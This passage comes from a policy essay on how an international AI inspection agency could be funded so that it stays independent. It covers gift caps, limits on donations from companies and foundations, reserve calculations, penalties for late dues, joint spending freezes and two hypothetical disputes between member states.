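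The cap should also apply to gifts across the whole agency. If members let the $400 million agency accept another $40 million in gifts and the United States gave all of it, the American share of total income would rise from 22 to 29 per cent. If no donor could give more than a quarter of the $40 million, the American share would stay close to 22 per cent.

WHO's members have regained some control over gifts as a whole. Since 2013 they have approved its entire budget, including the part that donors pay for. Their budget resolutions have also set ceilings on gifts for each of six categories of work, so a donor cannot expand a favourite category beyond what members approved. A ceiling doesn't bring money to a category that no donor wants to fund, so members also gave the director-general more freedom to spend dues on neglected work.

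All of these rules depend on people following them when money is short. Staff who refuse a gift may anger a government and lose the project, and Daugirdas warns that a rare exception can gradually become normal practice. Donors can make their demands orally, outside the written agreement. GCERF (2015), a fund for community projects against violent extremism, warned in a written policy that restricted gifts could undermine its board's authority. But it only encouraged donors to give unrestricted money and accepted that some had to attach conditions.

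Publishing the terms of each gift would make exceptions to the funding rules harder to hide. WHO and the UN human rights office publish how much each donor gave, but not the detailed conditions. An AI agency could publish every gift's donors, purpose and conditions, and name the official who approved it. Auditors could then check a random sample each year. Some donors might take their money to an agency with weaker rules. That would hurt an aid programme, but an inspectorate that pays for its core work from dues could do without those gifts.

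The treaty should cap gifts rather than ban them. Gifts can arrive quickly in an emergency, and Daugirdas notes that they can make an agency less vulnerable to members that withhold their dues. The treaty could suspend the cap for 90 days after an accident and require members' approval for any extension.

### Companies and foundations

WHO's members have set stricter funding rules for companies than for themselves. A framework they adopted in 2016 bars WHO from accepting money, goods or services from private companies for its work on standards. No equivalent rule covers gifts from governments, and staff judge those case by case.

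Goods and services might matter more to an AI agency than cash. A developer could offer free computing time, engineers on loan or early access to its models. Inspectors would need some of these, so the treaty should require companies to provide access. If access were voluntary, a company could withdraw it after a critical report.

Foundations are harder to classify. One whose endowment consists mostly of shares in an AI developer has nearly the same financial interest as the developer, even if its board is independent. The agency could treat any foundation with more than, say, a tenth of its assets in AI companies as a company. This would exclude some of the donors most interested in AI safety, and would be unfair to some of them. These limits would not apply to compulsory levies, because a company cannot choose when to pay them or attach conditions.

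A company could still ask its home government to make the gift instead. The cap on each donor would limit the amount, but rules about private money can't stop a government from acting for its industry.

### How long would the cash last?

A reserve protects an agency from a payer that stops paying, at least for a while. Suppose the agency spends the same amount every month, one or more members pay nothing, and all the others pay in full on 1 January. If s is the missing share of the dues and r is the reserve, measured in months of spending, the cash lasts for:

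12(1 − s) + r months

If a share s of the year's dues doesn't arrive, the rest covers 12(1 − s) months of spending. To last the whole year, the agency needs a reserve that covers the other 12s months.

| Missing share of dues | Cash lasts with a one-month reserve | With a three-month reserve | Reserve needed for a full year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22% (the largest payer on the UN scale) | 10.4 months | 12.4 months | 2.6 months, or $88 million |
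| 42% (the United States and China on the UN scale) | 8.0 months | 10.0 months | 5.0 months, or $168 million |
| 70% (roughly the United States on a computing key) | 4.6 months | 6.6 months | 8.4 months, or $280 million |

The IAEA's finances in 2026 offer a rough check on the formula. The United States and China owe 45 per cent of the agency's budget. *The Working Capital Fund for 2025* (IAEA, 2024) set the reserve at €15.21 million, or about 0.4 months of the spending proposed for 2026. If the reserve stayed at that level, the formula gives 7.0 months, so the money would have run out around 1 August, about two weeks before the mid-August date in the agency's June warning.

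The match is partly luck. The formula assumes that every member except the two largest payers had paid in January, but more than half of the members had still not paid by June, according to the EU's *Financial situation of the IAEA* (2026). Late payments by other members should have brought the date forward, so something else must have pushed it back, perhaps part payments, the settlement of old debts or slower spending.

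The UN's regular budget gives a similar result. Its $250 million working capital fund would cover about 0.9 months, so without American and Chinese money the cash should last 7.8 months, until late August. *UN warns funding may last only until end of August*, by Sichirliiscaia, reports that on 1 July the UN controller forecast that the money would run out by September, which is close to this estimate. But the UN had emptied the fund the previous autumn, and the United States had paid $160 million in February, so two errors in the estimate probably offset each other here as well.

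The formula also leaves out what managers do when they see a shortage coming. If they cut spending by 10 per cent from the first day, 7.0 months becomes 7.8, but they gain the extra weeks by cancelling inspections. They may also find cash elsewhere. During the IAEA's shortage in 2023, Grossi thanked the American ambassador for letting the agency use some money "in a creative way", according to World Nuclear News. That kept the agency open but left it owing a favour to one of its late payers. The formula shows how long an agency can operate, but the agency may lose its independence sooner if its director starts to soften reports months before the money runs out.

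A three-month reserve for the $400 million agency would require a one-time payment of $100 million from its members, including $22 million from the United States. Finance ministries dislike leaving that much money idle. Findlay suggested that the IAEA build an emergency fund more slowly, by putting each year's surplus into it instead of returning the money to members.

Findlay also proposed an endowment. If it earned 4 per cent a year, it would need $10 billion to fund the whole AI agency, or $1 billion to fund only a unit that spends $40 million a year analysing evidence and writing findings. Staff paid from either endowment would not depend on donors or on members in arrears, but members would also be less able to discipline them through the budget. Members should therefore have to approve spending from an endowment or a reserve, as they do with dues.

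### Penalties for paying late

UN members can lose their vote in the General Assembly once they owe two years' dues. This rule has forced payments only from members close to that limit, so an AI agency needs penalties that start earlier. The penalties should also be automatic, because members are reluctant to punish a powerful government by name.

The UN's June 2026 change to its credit rule is a mild version. Under the UN General Assembly's *Credit-return methodology* (2026), credit that results from a member's non-payment goes into a separate account in that member's name. Other credit owed to a member in debt automatically reduces that debt. Camelli explains in *How the Revised UN Credit-Return Methodology Works* that members keep the credit in the separate account but must pay the matching dues before they receive it. The rule will have little effect on a government that never intends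 to pay, but it applies without anyone having to accuse that government of wrongdoing.

The resolution also requires the Secretariat to record separately the members that could not pay because of outside financial constraints. Sanctions that block a government's bank transfers would be one example. An AI agency would need the same distinction, with a short list of acceptable reasons and an independent panel to apply it. Without the list and the panel, any late payer could claim that it was unable to pay.

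A double majority would allow a stronger automatic penalty. Members could weight the payers' half of the vote by the dues each government has paid, so a government that had paid nothing would have no weight in that half, and one that had paid part of its dues would have part of its weight. Governments often pay only some of what they owe. In 2025 the United States planned to pay 66 per cent of what it still owed the UN's food and agriculture agency and half of what it owed the Organization of American States, according to a document published by the White House budget office. With a sliding penalty, no government could keep its full influence by paying just enough to keep its debt under a limit.

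The IAEA urges members to say by 1 January when they will pay, so that it can forecast its cash. An AI agency could hold each member to the payment date it names. A member whose financial year starts in October could then choose October without penalty, and the agency would know how much to hold in reserve. A member whose payment was six months overdue would lose its vote on appointments. It would still receive safety warnings and inspections, because these protect other countries as much as they protect that member.

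Large payers would object to all of this, and one that is angry enough might accept losing its votes. Automatic penalties discourage late payment, but they cannot force a government to pay.

### A freeze that members impose together

Members still need a financial check that does not depend on one government's opinion. The 2026 American law that holds back a tenth of the money for UN bodies shows what to avoid. One condition is that the State Department confirm an agency is "taking credible steps to combat anti-Israel bias", according to Jewish Insider's *2026 State Dept. funding bill leverages U.S. funding to combat antisemitism* (2026). The Jerusalem Post reports that other conditions are a public website and proof that travel funds are used properly. Anyone can check a website, and an auditor can check travel claims, but the US government alone decides whether steps against bias are credible,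 and it also holds the money.

A joint freeze would give the power to find a breach and the power to stop spending to different bodies. An independent auditor would have to find in writing that a programme had breached the treaty before a majority of members could stop new spending on it. The freeze would last until the auditor confirmed that the programme's managers had fixed the problem. Each state would have one vote, and the payers' majority would not apply, because a large payer might be the one that gained from the breach.

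Members would have to keep paying their dues during a freeze, and the agency would hold the unspent money. If the money were returned, the largest payers would gain the most from every freeze and would have a reason to look for breaches. The freeze should also lapse after 90 days unless the auditor reports that the breach continues, so that members cannot close a programme simply by failing to revisit the freeze.

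The auditor's job would be much wider than an ordinary financial audit, because a clean opinion on the accounts, such as the IAEA received for 2025, does not show whether inspectors went to the right places. The AI agency's auditor would need access to secret risk assessments and enough technical staff to understand them. Members could appoint a panel of three from different regions for a single term and fund it before any other spending. Large contributors would still try to influence who sat on it. Governments with large AI industries would also have a serious objection to letting another group of outsiders see their companies' secrets.

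### Two disputes under the same rules

Suppose the $400 million agency has 100 members, a three-month reserve and all the rules above. State A pays 22 per cent of the dues.

In the first dispute, the agency inspects selectively. Its selection method, based on computing capacity and past violations, calls for 40 inspections in a year: 18 in State A, 8 in State B and 14 elsewhere. The director wants State B's support for a second term and quietly moves seven of State B's inspections to State A, leaving State A with 25 and State B with one.

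State A complains to the auditors and keeps paying its dues. The auditors compare the inspections with the method and find seven changes made without the written reason the treaty requires. A majority of members then freezes the travel money for inspections outside the plan. Planned inspections continue, including those in State A. The freeze ends after inspectors have made the seven missing visits to State B and the agency has begun to record a reason for every change.

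State A gets the number of inspections the treaty allows and no other concession. If it had withheld its dues, it might have obtained a senior post or fewer than 18 inspections. A small state could use the same procedure, but a threat to withhold its dues would get little attention, because a member paying 0.1 per cent could withhold only $400,000.

The procedure could fail in two ways. State B might persuade half of the members to vote against the freeze. The auditors' report would still be public, but the director would keep the money. Or the director might bias the plan by altering the risk scores that go into the method. Auditors who checked only whether inspectors had followed the plan would find nothing wrong, so they would also have to test a sample of the scores.

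In the second dispute, inspectors correctly find that a company in State A trained a model above the treaty's limit at an undeclared site. State A calls the finding biased and asks for an audit. The auditors find no breach by the agency, so members cannot freeze the inspection programme even if State A persuades most of them to try.

State A then withholds its $88 million in dues and cancels a $10 million gift. The gift did not fund core work, so the inspectors lose no money they need. The reserve covers the missing dues for the first year, with $12 million left over. State A loses its weight in the payers' vote immediately and its vote on appointments after six months. It cannot block the budget, which runs for three years.

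In the second year, the other members' $312 million and the last of the reserve keep the agency running until about 22 October. That gives it almost 22 months to publish the finding, defend it and inspect the site again. To reach the end of the year it needs another $76 million, so the other members would have to raise their dues by 24 per cent or accept cuts. A payer willing to withhold its dues for that long could still get its way.

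The same rules can therefore stop the first abuse and let the agency withstand the second for nearly two years, if no member pays much more than a fifth of the budget. If State A paid 70 per cent, the freeze would still work against selective inspections, but the agency would run out of money in mid-July of the first year. The ceiling on each member's dues would then matter more than the rules on votes, gifts or audits.

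These rules also would not stop State A from threatening something other than the agency's budget. It could threaten to cut aid to other members, as Saudi Arabia did with UN relief programmes, or to impose tariffs on countries that supported the finding.

Both disputes could also arise from the same visit. Suppose the inspectors discovered the undeclared site during one of the seven visits that should have gone to State B. State A would have a valid complaint about how the agency chose the site, but the finding would still be correct. A criminal court might exclude such evidence to discourage illegal searches, but ignoring a dangerous model could endanger every member. The treaty should therefore say that a breach in choosing a site can lead to a freeze but does not cancel an accurate finding. This should be agreed in advance, because State A would probably refuse to accept it once the dispute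 had begun.
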